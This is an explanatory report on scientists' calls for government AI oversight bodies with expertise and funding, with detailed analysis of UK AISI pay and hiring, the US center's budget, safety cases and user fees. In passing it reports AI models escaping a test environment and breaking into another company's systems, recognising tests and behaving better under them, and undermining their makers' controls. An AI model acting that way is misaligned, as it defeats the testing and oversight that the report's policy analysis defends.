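# Calls for government AI oversight bodies with expertise and funding to match the frontier companies

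## What the scientists asked governments to build, and why

Government bodies that oversee AI examine the systems private companies build. They focus on frontier companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, the few firms that develop the most capable general-purpose models. These firms know far more about their models than any ministry does. Since October 2023, groups of leading AI scientists have urged governments to narrow that gap by building oversight bodies with much more money, technical skill and authority than existing plans provided. The United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union each run a body that does part of this work.

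Evaluations and safety cases are two kinds of evidence that come up repeatedly. An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do, especially anything dangerous, such as breaking into a computer network. When outsiders run the test before the company releases the model, it is called pre-deployment testing. A safety case is the developer's structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptably low. It usually includes test results and explains why they should be reassuring.

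### The requests, from Oxford to London

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring Chinese and Western scientists together to draft joint statements. Yoshua Bengio (Université de Montréal), Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang (Tsinghua University, Beijing), and Stuart Russell (University of California, Berkeley) started the dialogues. The first meeting took place near Oxford in October 2023, shortly before the British government's AI Safety Summit. Russell's research group, the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), published the full statement in *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023).

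The Oxford signatories wanted governments to register every model above a set level of capability, monitor large data centers, track AI incidents and require independent audits of frontier developers. They also wanted red lines that would trigger an immediate shutdown if crossed. Developers of the most advanced models would have to show "to regulators' satisfaction" that their systems will not cross those lines, during training as well as before release. This requires a competent regulator, but the signatories did not explain how a state would staff or pay for one. The closest they came was a call for "a global network of dedicated AI safety research and governance institutions."

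A second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, defined the red lines. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists five: an AI system should not copy or improve itself without human approval, unduly increase its own power, substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction, carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks by itself, or consistently mislead its designers or regulators about any of this. Under the proposal, domestic regulators would register models and large training runs and adopt requirements that match across borders. Unlike the Oxford audits, which examine companies, an international audit would then check each country's regulations, and access to global markets would depend on the result.

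The most direct request for resources came two months later, when *Science* published "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" by Yao, Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and 22 co-authors. Bengio and Hinton are both winners of the 2018 Turing Award, computing's best-known prize. The paper's 2023 preprint, *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, had already asked for national institutions with "strong technical expertise and the authority to act swiftly," but its main text did not address what they should cost. The *Science* version added that they need "far greater funding and talent" than almost any current policy plan would give them. The University of Oxford's press release, *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks*, illustrated the point by comparing the budgets of the US AI Safety Institute and the Food and Drug Administration.

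The preprint also proposed that regulators require model registration, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers, monitor the use of supercomputers, and get access to advanced models before release to test for dangerous abilities. It said governments should be ready to license the development of exceptionally capable future systems, and to pause it. It recommended exempting small and predictable models from most of these requirements.

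Bengio and colleagues do not ask in the main text that an overseer match a frontier company's budget, headcount or pay. They mention a shortage of talent but give no salary figures. They measure their requests against what governments were planning in 2024. That standard is lower than parity with the companies and also vaguer, because a government could triple a tiny budget and it would still be unclear whether it had done enough.

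The one-third figure, which also causes confusion, refers to spending on safety research, not to a regulator's budget. A government could meet the target without having an oversight institution. The signatories at Oxford called on leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research and development money on safety, and on government agencies to fund academic and non-profit research on safety and governance in at least the same proportion. The preprint and the Beijing statement set similar targets for companies and public funders.

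These texts also contain no published calculation to support the fraction. Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organization, reported that a speaker at its forum proposed 10 percent. Whatever the right share is, funding seems too low in at least one area. The Paris Peace Forum (2026) consulted researchers and funders in ten countries and judged that research that anticipates misuse of AI is underfunded.

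At the third IDAIS meeting, in Venice in September 2024, the signatories dropped the specific fraction and asked for global research funds that would grow to "a significant fraction" of the world's AI research and development spending. By then several governments had founded AI safety institutes, and in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) the scientists asked states to "sufficiently resource" them, again without naming a sum. They also wanted an international body above the national ones, which would bring together the safety authorities of different countries and ensure that each state adopted a minimum set of precautions: model registration, disclosure, and tripwires, which are warning signs that set off an agreed response. Later it could set standards and help enforce them. In *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic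 Risks* (2024), Zhang, one of the conveners, credited the IDAIS statements with informing policy in many countries, including China, but gave no example.

In Shanghai in July 2025, the scientists shifted their emphasis to AI systems that deceive people. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) lists three requests: safety assurance from frontier developers, red lines that outsiders can verify, and research on systems that are safe by design. An international body would coordinate standards and verification. Much of this repeats the earlier statements, but the signatories now held that some existing systems had already shown the ability and tendency to undermine their makers' controls.

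The statement from a fifth meeting, held in London in April 2026, is the most specific about what a state must be able to do for itself. Its English text appears in Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). The statement calls for countries that lead in AI to develop "domestic capacity" to evaluate frontier systems for the dangers of cyberattacks and help with biological weapons. It also calls for authorities to get early access to the riskiest biological systems, "so consequential judgements are not left to developers alone," and for governments and developers to write the thresholds for testing cyber abilities into a legal compact. It sets no budget and does not repeat the earlier one-third target.

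According to Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026), an open letter in October 2026, whose signers again included Hinton and Bengio, called for an international body to set containment standards for models capable of cyberattacks and to keep a register of serious incidents. A month earlier, six companies had signed a White House accord on voluntary safety measures. The accord has no formal enforcement mechanism.

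### The argument for expert public institutions

The case for these proposals has four premises. AI progress is fast and hard to predict, and laws take a long time to pass. Competition rewards companies that cut corners on safety. Tests can miss dangers, so judging their results takes skill. Other hazardous industries already have expert overseers.

To support the first premise, Bengio and colleagues point to GPT-2, an OpenAI language model that could not reliably count to ten in 2019. Four years later, such models were writing software. The London signatories cite more recent progress. Within two years, frontier systems went from scoring well below PhD-level experts to outscoring them on troubleshooting laboratory work and drafting experimental protocols. When models change this quickly, a legislature that writes detailed technical rules will often regulate the previous generation. The scientists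 therefore want a body that can adjust requirements without waiting for a new statute.

Unpredictability can also count against early action. *Radical Optionality* raises the worry that a precautionary approach offers little guidance on what to regulate, because it starts from uncertainty about the risks, and that strict rules may stifle useful innovation or push development into countries with less oversight. Its answer, which is close to the scientists' position, is that governments can first build strong institutions with flexible authority and good information, and settle the rules later. The University of Oxford's press release describes a similar approach, in which requirements tighten automatically when models reach certain capabilities and relax if progress slows.

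This answer works well for staff and information, which are useful under almost any forecast, but less well for authority. Giving an agency the power to halt a company's development program is already a large regulatory decision, and governments would be making it under the same uncertainty that the critics complain of.

The premise about competition is an old one in economics, and the preprint uses the standard comparison to a manufacturer that saves money by releasing waste into a river. An AI developer that skips expensive safety work keeps the gain and passes much of the risk to everyone else. But companies also have reputations and customers to lose, and they sometimes act cautiously. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop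 biological weapons.

Yet company staff seem to doubt that voluntary restraint will hold. The Future of Life Institute's *The most urgent warning shot yet* (2026) reports that in July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies asked for the "tools" to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune (2026) that the signers did not want a pause, and that the companies want the option of slowing down later with a third party's support. A company that could slow down alone without losing ground would hardly need that support. That same month Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed that the US government help launch a standards body for AI risks, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). This suggests that people at the frontier companies feel the pressure the scientists describe, though it does not prove that any company has cut corners.

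The objection is harder to answer when applied to countries, because a national regulator restrains only the companies within its reach, and their foreign rivals may benefit. The Beijing signatories proposed making access to global markets depend on meeting common standards. That could work if the largest markets acted together, but if one of them stayed out, its companies would still have a large home market.

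According to the preprint, developers discover some abilities of frontier systems only during training or well after release, and so far they can examine large models only by trial and error. The Venice signatories wrote that tests give a "coarse-grained understanding" of a model, which is not enough to guarantee safety. The problem has since grown. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, and a model that can do so may behave better in the test than outside it. Testing can also be dangerous. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from an internal test environment and, as Fortune reported, broken into another company's production systems.

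If nobody can test these models reliably, a government's experts may not run the tests any better than the company's, but they would still help in interpreting the results. An official without technical training is likely to assume that a model that passes is safe, while a specialist will ask how hard the testers tried to make it fail. Hiring experts cannot replace research, however, and a large testing office would give a government a false sense of security if the science of testing did not advance. The Venice signatories seem to have recognized this, since they asked for both safety institutes and independent research on how to verify developers' claims.

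LeCun, who did not sign the October 2026 letter, disputes the diagnosis. Reuters reports that he thinks the recent security incidents mainly reflect engineering failures and do not point to existential risks from AI. If he is right, there is still a case for technically skilled inspectors, because engineering failures are what aircraft and reactor inspectors look for. But the case for exceptional powers, such as a right to stop development altogether, is weaker.

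Bengio and colleagues cite pharmaceuticals, finance and nuclear energy as precedents, fields where society needs governance and uses it effectively. The comparison is weaker than it looks because general-purpose AI models have no agreed measure of danger and no obvious limit on their possible uses. Drug regulators, by contrast, can check whether trial patients recovered, and bank supervisors can count capital. Finance is also an awkward example because expert supervisors were in place before the 2008 crisis and did not prevent it.

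The exemption for small models answers the complaint about bureaucracy but does nothing about measurement. The precedents support the more modest claim that when a product is dangerous and hard to understand, societies have usually wanted someone other than the seller to understand it too. Specialists outside the IDAIS circle appear to agree. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), an expert survey on reducing the largest risks, concludes that regulation should mandate independent oversight and robust reporting.

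### The burden of proof, and who can judge the proof

In the *Science* version of their proposal, Bengio and colleagues doubt that governments can quickly build the expertise needed for reliable technical evaluation. If they are right, the institutions they ask for may not be ready in time to do the testing. They therefore propose shifting the burden of proof to developers, who know their systems best. A developer would have to make a safety case, as companies already do in aviation, and the regulator would decide whether it is good enough.

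If the government has to prove that an AI system is dangerous, uncertain cases tend to be released, and a weak regulator means more releases. Shifting the burden of proof to the company makes waiting more likely when safety is uncertain. The company also pays for most of the work, because it has to run the experiments and write up the argument, while a reviewer only has to find the weakest step.

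A safety case reduces the expertise a government needs, but officials still have to know enough to assess it. Officials who cannot follow a safety case can either approve it on trust, which amounts to self-regulation, or reject every case, which no government would keep up for long. In the scheme proposed by Bengio and colleagues, governments avoid this by setting the risk thresholds, employing experts and outside auditors to assess the cases, and running their own evaluations.

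The Venice signatories set a demanding standard for a safety case, defining it as a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community that a system's design is safe. They suggested that states could require independent experts to approve it before further training or release. For example, a company might claim that its new model cannot help an untrained person make a dangerous pathogen, and submit an experiment as its main evidence. In the experiment, one hundred people without laboratory training attempt a harmless stand-in for the real task. Fifty may use the model and fifty may use only the internet. Nobody in either group succeeds.

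The result may look conclusive to a lay reader, but it is compatible, at the usual level of confidence, with a true success rate of nearly 6 percent, or 58 people in every thousand who try. If each person with access to the model had a probability *p* of succeeding, the chance that all fifty would fail is (1 − *p*)^50, which falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 0.058. Whether a society can accept that rate is a political question that the company should not be the one to answer. The internet group also failed completely, so the task may have been too hard to reveal any help that the model gave, and scores for partial progress would be more informative.

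A biologist would look at what the participants had to do. The London signatories, in the text from Tsinghua University, report that models help substantially with writing virology protocols, compared with the internet alone, but that as of mid-2025 they could help non-experts with only some steps of laboratory work. The same model can do well on paper and poorly at the bench, so a reviewer has to know which steps stop real attempts. The choice of participants matters just as much. Testing novices reveals little about what a trained microbiologist could do with the same system, and the London signatories want tests for both groups. NTI's *Statement on Biosecurity Risks* also raises the possibility that AI-enabled biological tools could help design pathogens more dangerous than those in nature, which an experiment with beginners could not test.

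The remaining questions are for a machine-learning engineer. Did the company test the model with its refusals switched off? Did anyone retrain it on biological data or connect it to specialist software, as a determined misuser might? Did it show signs of recognizing the test? If the company will publish the model's weights, the numerical values that make it work, users can remove its safeguards, so the case for its safety has to rest on what the model is unable to do. The developers of several models released in 2025 could no longer rule out such help, so they based their case on safeguards instead. That kind of case is harder to review because the reviewer has to judge whether a filter that stopped last month's attacks will stop next month's, and the London signatories describe current safeguards as fragile and "routinely bypassed."

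To answer these questions, reviewers need the raw data and the model itself as well as the document, and time to repeat at least some of the tests. The Venice signatories therefore wanted outside auditors to have access to a developer's staff, systems and records. Other countries also have an interest in the answers, and a safety case that only the company and one friendly agency have read will do little to reassure the Chinese government or the EU. Dong complains in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that when an American model is certified as safe, outsiders can hardly tell whether the developer assessed it alone or with other institutions.

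Reviewing this one claim might take a virologist with laboratory experience, a statistician and a few engineers some weeks, a small fraction of the effort that went into the model. But the agency would have to repeat the review for cyberattacks and for each major release from each company, and frontier companies would like to hire everyone on the team.

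## The UK AI Security Institute: hiring experts on government pay

The British government was the first to try to build such a team. In 2023 it committed £100 million to what became the Frontier AI Taskforce, a small group inside the science ministry led by Ian Hogarth, a technology investor. The Taskforce recruited researchers from universities and AI companies. At the Bletchley Park summit that November, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak turned it into a permanent body, the AI Safety Institute. Ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025.

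AISI is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), so its staff are civil servants. It has about 200 staff, more than 100 of them in technical jobs, according to its June 2026 job advertisement, *Director AISI*. In *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026), HM Treasury promised the institute an additional £120 million, more than the Taskforce's starting fund.

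### The pay gap

The June advertisement offered the next director £100,000 to £162,500 a year. The closest private equivalent may be OpenAI's head of preparedness, who leads the company's work on severe risks from its models. OpenAI advertised that post in December 2025 at $555,000 plus shares. At October 2026 exchange rates, the top of the British range is about $218,000. The civil service also pays 28.97 percent of salary into a pension, bringing the total to roughly $281,000, about half of OpenAI's offer excluding shares. The AISI director helps run a larger organization than most corporate safety teams and also deals with ministers and intelligence agencies.

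The gap for researchers is similar. In 2025 AISI advertised technical jobs at about £65,000 to £145,000, depending on seniority. A special allowance for technical staff made up around half of senior pay, because ordinary civil service salaries are far lower. In the same year frontier companies commonly advertised research jobs at more than $300,000 (about £225,000).

Shares account for much more of the pay gap than salary does. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that OpenAI's stock-based pay averaged about $1.5 million per employee. Awards vary widely between employees, and staff cannot always sell shares in a private company when they want to. Even so, doubling the salary of AISI's best-paid researchers would close only about an eighth of the gap with an OpenAI employee who earned a $300,000 salary and received the average share award. To compete on money, the government would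 have to pay an engineer many times the prime minister's salary.

AISI can also hire people who don't have offers like that. Many safety researchers work at universities and nonprofits, and a typical British lecturer earns less than the bottom of AISI's pay range.

### Getting around the hiring rules

The civil service also hires slowly. By law, departments must choose officials on merit after a fair and open competition. This rule stops ministers from giving jobs to friends, but it means departments must advertise, wait for applications, sift them and convene a panel. The people AISI wants normally go from application to starting work in one week, according to *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) by the Civil Service Commission, the regulator that enforces the rule.

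Section 12 of the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act lets the Commission exempt an appointment from open competition if the needs of the civil service justify it. DSIT argued that they did, because AISI had to start work quickly and the rest of government did not have the skills. But an ordinary exemption also causes delay, since the Commission must approve each senior appointment in advance.

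The Commission and AISI therefore piloted "class approvals," which cover a type of job instead of a named person. The Commission agrees to the conditions, including the type of role and how AISI will assess candidates. AISI then finds a candidate, holds several technical and behavioral interviews, and makes an offer without asking the Commission again. DSIT reports the hire afterward. The pilot began with a small number of posts, and the Commission raised the limit as AISI's reporting improved. Other organizations now use the same approach.

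The Commission gives no figure for how long AISI takes to hire someone, but a week seems optimistic because officials also need security clearance. Nationality rules further limit who can apply. The director's post was open to British, Irish and many Commonwealth and European citizens, but not to people with only American or Chinese citizenship. The United States and China train a large share of the world's AI researchers.

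The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* lists 15 people whom AISI hired this way in 2025, including the heads of testing and alignment, the chief information security officer, and several research and software engineers. Pay Band 2 is the usual grade of a director in charge of a whole division, and the list includes anyone with that grade or level of pay. DSIT has therefore given some engineers the grade or pay of senior managers, which most ministries would find hard to explain to their other staff.

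All 15 appointments last 24 months, so most will end in 2027. To keep these people longer, DSIT would have to return to the Commission or hold an open competition. Two years is a reasonable stay for someone on leave from a fast-moving field, but an institution that replaces its head of testing every two years will lose a lot of knowledge about how earlier tests went wrong. Fixed terms may also make researchers hesitate to antagonize the companies most likely to hire them next. There is no evidence that this has affected AISI's findings, but permanent posts would reduce the risk.

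### Why people come, and who has moved on

On its website, the AI Security Institute promises recruits a startup-like structure, large computing resources and "priority access to top models." That access may matter more than a higher salary to a safety researcher outside the companies, since a university cannot offer unreleased models to study. Senior staff have come from the companies. Geoffrey Irving, who became AISI's chief scientist, came from Google DeepMind, and Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, had worked at OpenAI. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, judge that AISI has brought top technical talent into government despite the lower pay.

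The director's post has been less stable. Oliver Ilott, an early director, now oversees emerging technology and AI at DSIT. In *Our 2025 year in review*, Beaumont (2025) wrote as director that he had joined only a few months before. DSIT was advertising the post again by June 2026, and in September the director was Henry de Zoete, who had advised Sunak on AI. DSIT expects directors to stay at least three years, but this is not binding.

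### What the staff have produced

By December 2025, AISI had evaluated more than 30 models in two years, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). Cavanaugh and Camilleri, relying on DSIT's annual report, write that its staff have found dozens of vulnerabilities in tests before release. That number is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the flaws were or how many the developers fixed. AISI says its testing has led to "concrete safety improvements," which is plausible, but the ministry and the companies both have reasons to describe the work as a success. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) gives a larger figure of over 1,000 vulnerabilities, but that figure comes from two pilots that used AI to find weaknesses in government computer systems.

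Other organizations' adoption of AISI's tools is better evidence, because it was voluntary. AISI wrote Inspect, a software framework for running evaluations, and published it for anyone to use. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes and independent evaluators now use it, including some in the United States. A shared framework lets one team rerun another's test and compare the results, which matters if governments are going to rely on each other's findings. Ten other countries have set up similar bodies, often with British help.

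Ministers also learn things from AISI's research that they could not easily learn from the companies. In one study, its staff compared the hacking abilities of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, with those of closed models. They found that the recent open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as frontier closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Ministers can use the gap as a rough estimate of how long the country has to prepare after a closed model first shows a dangerous skill, before an open one matches it. A developer that sells closed models would have a commercial interest in how large the gap appears.

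Through its Alignment Project, the institute has also awarded over £27 million to more than 60 outside teams that study how to make AI systems behave as intended.

### Seventeen days without new models

AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model, so it could not require access when Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from it early in the autumn of 2026 and released the model only to a set of US organizations. The US government had already been deciding who could use the newest American models, a practice that *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) described in July. Then, on September 22, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, as *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported.

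Two days later Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had tested them. A senior official told Politico that the aim was to secure US systems first, and gave a second reason: "Because they're American companies." A British official confirmed the report the next day, according to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*.

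The White House soon changed its mind. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) cited an October 11 Telegraph report that American developers could again give AISI early access to their models. The next day Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, confirmed that the institute was evaluating the latest generation of models, after work with the developers and the US government.

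Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports. It was longer for Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic had withheld that model before Politico's story appeared. For the models launched on September 22, any test that AISI began after access returned came after release. The interruption was short, but it covered the period when a warning would have been most useful.

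Bengio and colleagues asked for authority as well as talent. AISI had recruited the talent but lacked the authority, so more money or better scientists would not have helped. The dispute also threatened its hiring, because access to new models is one of the main things it can offer recruits in place of company pay.

### Should AISI have legal powers?

The case for a statute is that an inspector who relies on voluntary access can lose it at any time, and so has a reason to avoid offending the companies. A company with a worrying result could stop sharing information, and the public might never learn why. Liam Byrne, a Labour member of Parliament whose committee published a report on AI safety in November 2026, raised a related complaint with Prime Minister Andy Burnham. He said that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence about how the company uses AI to keep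 AI safe, according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). A legal right to information would at least let AISI see what a company had removed.

A British law might not have prevented the September dispute. Parliament could require companies to let AISI test a model before selling it in Britain, but that rule would not have applied to Mythos 5.1, which was not on sale there. If the White House asked a company to withhold from AISI a model that was about to go on sale, the company would have to disobey one government or delay its British launch. Most frontier companies are American, and Britain is a much smaller market than the United States. A law would still be useful in the more ordinary case, where a company is reluctant to allow testing and Washington has no objection.

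Supporters of the voluntary approach can point out that it has already given AISI regular access to products before they go on sale, which few regulators have. A statute has to define what a company must hand over, and companies facing penalties tend to hand over only that, through their lawyers, while engineers working together on a problem share more. Enforcement would also involve inspections and legal disputes, which would take up the time of the hundred or so specialists who now do the research unless the government paid for new staff.

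Cavanaugh and Camilleri accept that AISI can no longer take early access for granted, but their main proposal is to make it less dependent on access. They want AISI to help British firms that test AI systems become trusted suppliers, and to set the requirements those firms must meet to work on critical infrastructure. They also think it could act as an honest broker in international research, because Britain is not one of the two AI superpowers. These activities would give AISI a useful role even in a year when the companies shared little. They would not replace early testing, however, because the government would not learn from them what an unreleased model can do.

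A narrower law might avoid some of these problems. Parliament could require developers to report serious incidents and answer AISI's questions about models already in use in Britain, but keep testing before release voluntary. The government has moved slightly in this direction. In October the Cabinet Office said it would consider using the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill and related rules to cover serious AI incidents and near misses, and Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary." But the bill mainly concerns the security of essential services, data centers and their technology suppliers. As described so far, it would not give AISI a right to examine a frontier model.

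### The letter of November 29

AISI's influence with ministers was evident a few weeks later. In a letter dated November 29, its directors warned Burnham that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that this appeared to be speeding up development. They thought AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, though they stressed that they "remain highly uncertain" (De Zoete and Burnikell, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). They also saw "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that these would work on more powerful systems (The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026).

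The following day, Burnham read a parliamentary committee two passages from the letter, and that afternoon he published it in full. Few bodies of 200 people can change a prime minister's public position that quickly. But companies hold much of the evidence on how they use AI in their own research, so Burnham also had to phone Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind that weekend to find out what they were seeing.

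The measures that followed gave AISI more work but no power to compel anyone. The Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that AISI will publish proposals for international standards before the next G20 meeting and that Burnham will chair a new Cabinet committee on AI. He asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation. The announcement also mentions £500 million from the October Budget, but that sum also covers cyber defenses and protection for schools, hospitals and councils, and AISI's share is the £120 million the Treasury had already announced.

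Burnham also wants independent experts to check how developers manage risks, possibly from inside the companies. If AISI supplied them, placing five people in each of three companies would take up to 15 percent of its current technical staff, and they would work every day beside company employees who earn several times as much.

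## The US center for testing AI models: funding and political independence

The American counterpart of AISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Its budget was the same in May 2024, when Bengio and colleagues called for far greater funding.

### Three names and one budget

The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, around the time of the Bletchley Park summit. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards. In 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the institute access to new models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. By October 2026 it had become the Center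 for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a name that uses President Trump's preferred term for AI.

The center's staff test commercial AI systems for cyber, chemical and biological threats, analyze leading Chinese models and assess how fast AI is progressing, according to *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026). NIST also expects the center to help spread American AI abroad. The center tests what companies agree to share, and if it finds a danger, it can only warn the developer and other agencies, not block the model. ABC News reports that the administration has not said how it will check that companies keep to the voluntary accord of September 2026.

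Congress's instructions for fiscal 2026, which Federal Budget IQ quotes, provide at least $55 million for all of NIST's AI work, including "up to" $10 million for the center. Gates and Szakal, who work on NIST's budget and planning, put the center's current funding at $11 million.

### What "comparable funding" could mean

Anthropic reported revenue of $17 billion and an operating loss of $567 million for the third quarter of 2026, so its operating costs were about $17.6 billion, or around $70 billion a year at that rate. The center's yearly budget equals about 80 minutes of Anthropic's revenue. If the government matched the company's spending, it would have little use for most of the money, because a testing body does not have to train frontier models or serve millions of customers.

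A narrower target would be to match only what a company spends on safety, but frontier companies do not publish the figures needed for a proper comparison. If safety work took 1 percent of Anthropic's operating costs, it would come to about $700 million a year, 70 times the center's budget. Safety spending is also a bad basis for a regulator's budget, because a company that dismissed half its safety team would lower its overseer's target budget just when the company needed closer inspection.

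A third approach starts from the cost of an expert. If the British institute has eight times the center's budget, it spends about $80 million a year, or $400,000 for each of its 200 staff, including computing and research grants. At that rate, the center's $10 million would support 25 people. If the center had to match an OpenAI researcher's salary and average share award, the same money would pay for five people and leave nothing for computing.

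The center also has far less money than regulators in other fields. The University of Oxford compared it with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), whose budget of $6.7 billion was 670 times as large. The comparison is a little unfair, since the FDA also inspects food plants and drug factories and oversees products worth roughly $3.6 trillion a year. Its budget is about 0.19 percent of that amount. The same share of Anthropic's sales, at the third-quarter rate, would be roughly $125 million. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission spends a little under $1 billion a year and oversees 94 power reactors, along with other nuclear sites, so the AI center's whole budget is about what that agency spends per reactor.

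However, a company's sales don't reliably indicate how dangerous its models are. A model that only the company's own researchers use earns nothing directly, but it may be more dangerous than any model the company sells.

The scientists' argument best supports a budget based on the cost of experts. They want officials who can judge a safety case, so the budget should depend on the number of cases and how long each takes to review. Suppose six companies each release four major models a year, and each release comes with three safety cases, covering biology, cyberattacks and loss of control. If each case takes five specialists six weeks, the work would take 2,160 person-weeks, or 48 people working 45 weeks a year. At $400,000 each, they would cost about $19 million a year.

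That is nearly double the present budget, and it leaves nothing for research on better tests, which the scientists also wanted. The assumptions could easily be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. If the reviews took half as long, the center could just afford them, but only if nobody worked on Chinese models or technical standards. A government can be competent to judge these companies with a far smaller budget than theirs. Even $100 million, which would pay for reviews, research and a good deal of computing, is about 0.14 percent of what Anthropic alone spends at its current rate.

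### Fees and separate pay scales

Congress could find that money in taxes. In several other fields it lets regulators charge the companies they oversee.

The FDA had too few reviewers in the 1980s, and new drugs often waited more than two years for a decision. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, companies pay a fee when they apply for approval, and the agency uses the money to hire more reviewers and commits to deadlines. Congress must also maintain its own contribution so that fees don't replace tax money. An application with clinical data now costs more than $4 million, and fees supplied nearly half of the $6.7 billion in the Oxford comparison. If AI developers paid the same fee for each of the 24 releases in the example above, they would raise about $100 million a year.

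Carpenter, Chernew and colleagues compared approval times for new drugs with FDA staff numbers before and after the fees began (*Approval Times for New Drugs*, 2003). Reviews were faster when the FDA had more staff, and it did not seem to matter whether fees or taxes paid for them. The case for fees is therefore mainly that Congress will agree to them. An AI testing center would benefit just as much from an ordinary appropriation of the same size, if it could rely on receiving it every year.

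The deadlines that came with the money may have done some harm. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) compared drugs that the FDA approved in the two months before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times. Those approved just before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later leaving the market for safety reasons. The estimate is very imprecise (confidence interval 1.3 to 27.8) because few drugs are ever withdrawn, and FDA staff disputed the data. Still, AI companies release models much more often than drug companies release drugs, and they would presumably want reviews finished within weeks.

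Some financial regulators have more control over their funding or pay than ordinary federal departments do. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, funds itself by charging those banks fees and does not need an annual vote in Congress. In 1989 Congress let the main banking regulators set their own pay outside the general federal scale, because the regulators were losing examiners to the banks. It gave the Securities and Exchange Commission similar freedom in 2002. These agencies still pay less than Wall Street, but they can offer experienced specialists considerably more than an ordinary department can.

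The best evidence on the value of examiners comes from an unplanned loss of staff in 1983, when a regional office that supervised savings and loan associations moved from Little Rock to Dallas and most of its supervisory staff did not go with it. *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2021) compares lenders in that region with similar lenders elsewhere. Although their legal duties had not changed, the region's lenders took more risks when there were fewer examiners, and their failures later cost more. The AI center has no such legal duties to enforce, so extra staff there would probably have a weaker effect on companies' behavior.

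Fees can also make a regulator dependent on the companies that pay them. The FDA negotiates its fee program with the drug industry every five years, which gives companies a say in how quickly the agency works. The problem was worse at the Office of Thrift Supervision, because lenders could choose their regulator by changing their type of charter, and a single lender, Washington Mutual, supplied more than a tenth of the office's revenue. Washington Mutual failed in 2008, the largest bank failure in American history, and Congress abolished the office two years later.

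An AI regulator would be more exposed than the FDA to pressure from the companies it regulates, since a few companies would pay most of its fees. Congress could reduce this risk by fixing the fee in law, making every large developer pay whether or not it cooperates with testing, and giving the regulator the money regardless of its findings. These measures would not protect the regulator from the president. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau gets its money from the Federal Reserve so that it doesn't depend on annual appropriations, yet in early 2025 its acting director, a Trump appointee, told staff to stop most of their work and declined to request more funds.

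### The attempt to raise the budget

The main bill on CAISSI, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), does not include fees on this scale. As drafted in June 2026, it would establish the center in law for five years and authorize $20 million a year from taxes. Congress would have to pass a separate appropriation before the center received any of that money.

The bill would also let the Commerce Department hire up to 15 technical experts outside the normal rules, with basic pay as high as the vice president's official salary, a little under $300,000. That is close to what a frontier company pays a researcher, excluding shares. The center could hire other staff on ordinary federal pay, which tops out at just under $200,000 for most specialists. Fifteen people could cover biology or cyberattacks well, but they would struggle to cover both along with the center's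 other subjects.

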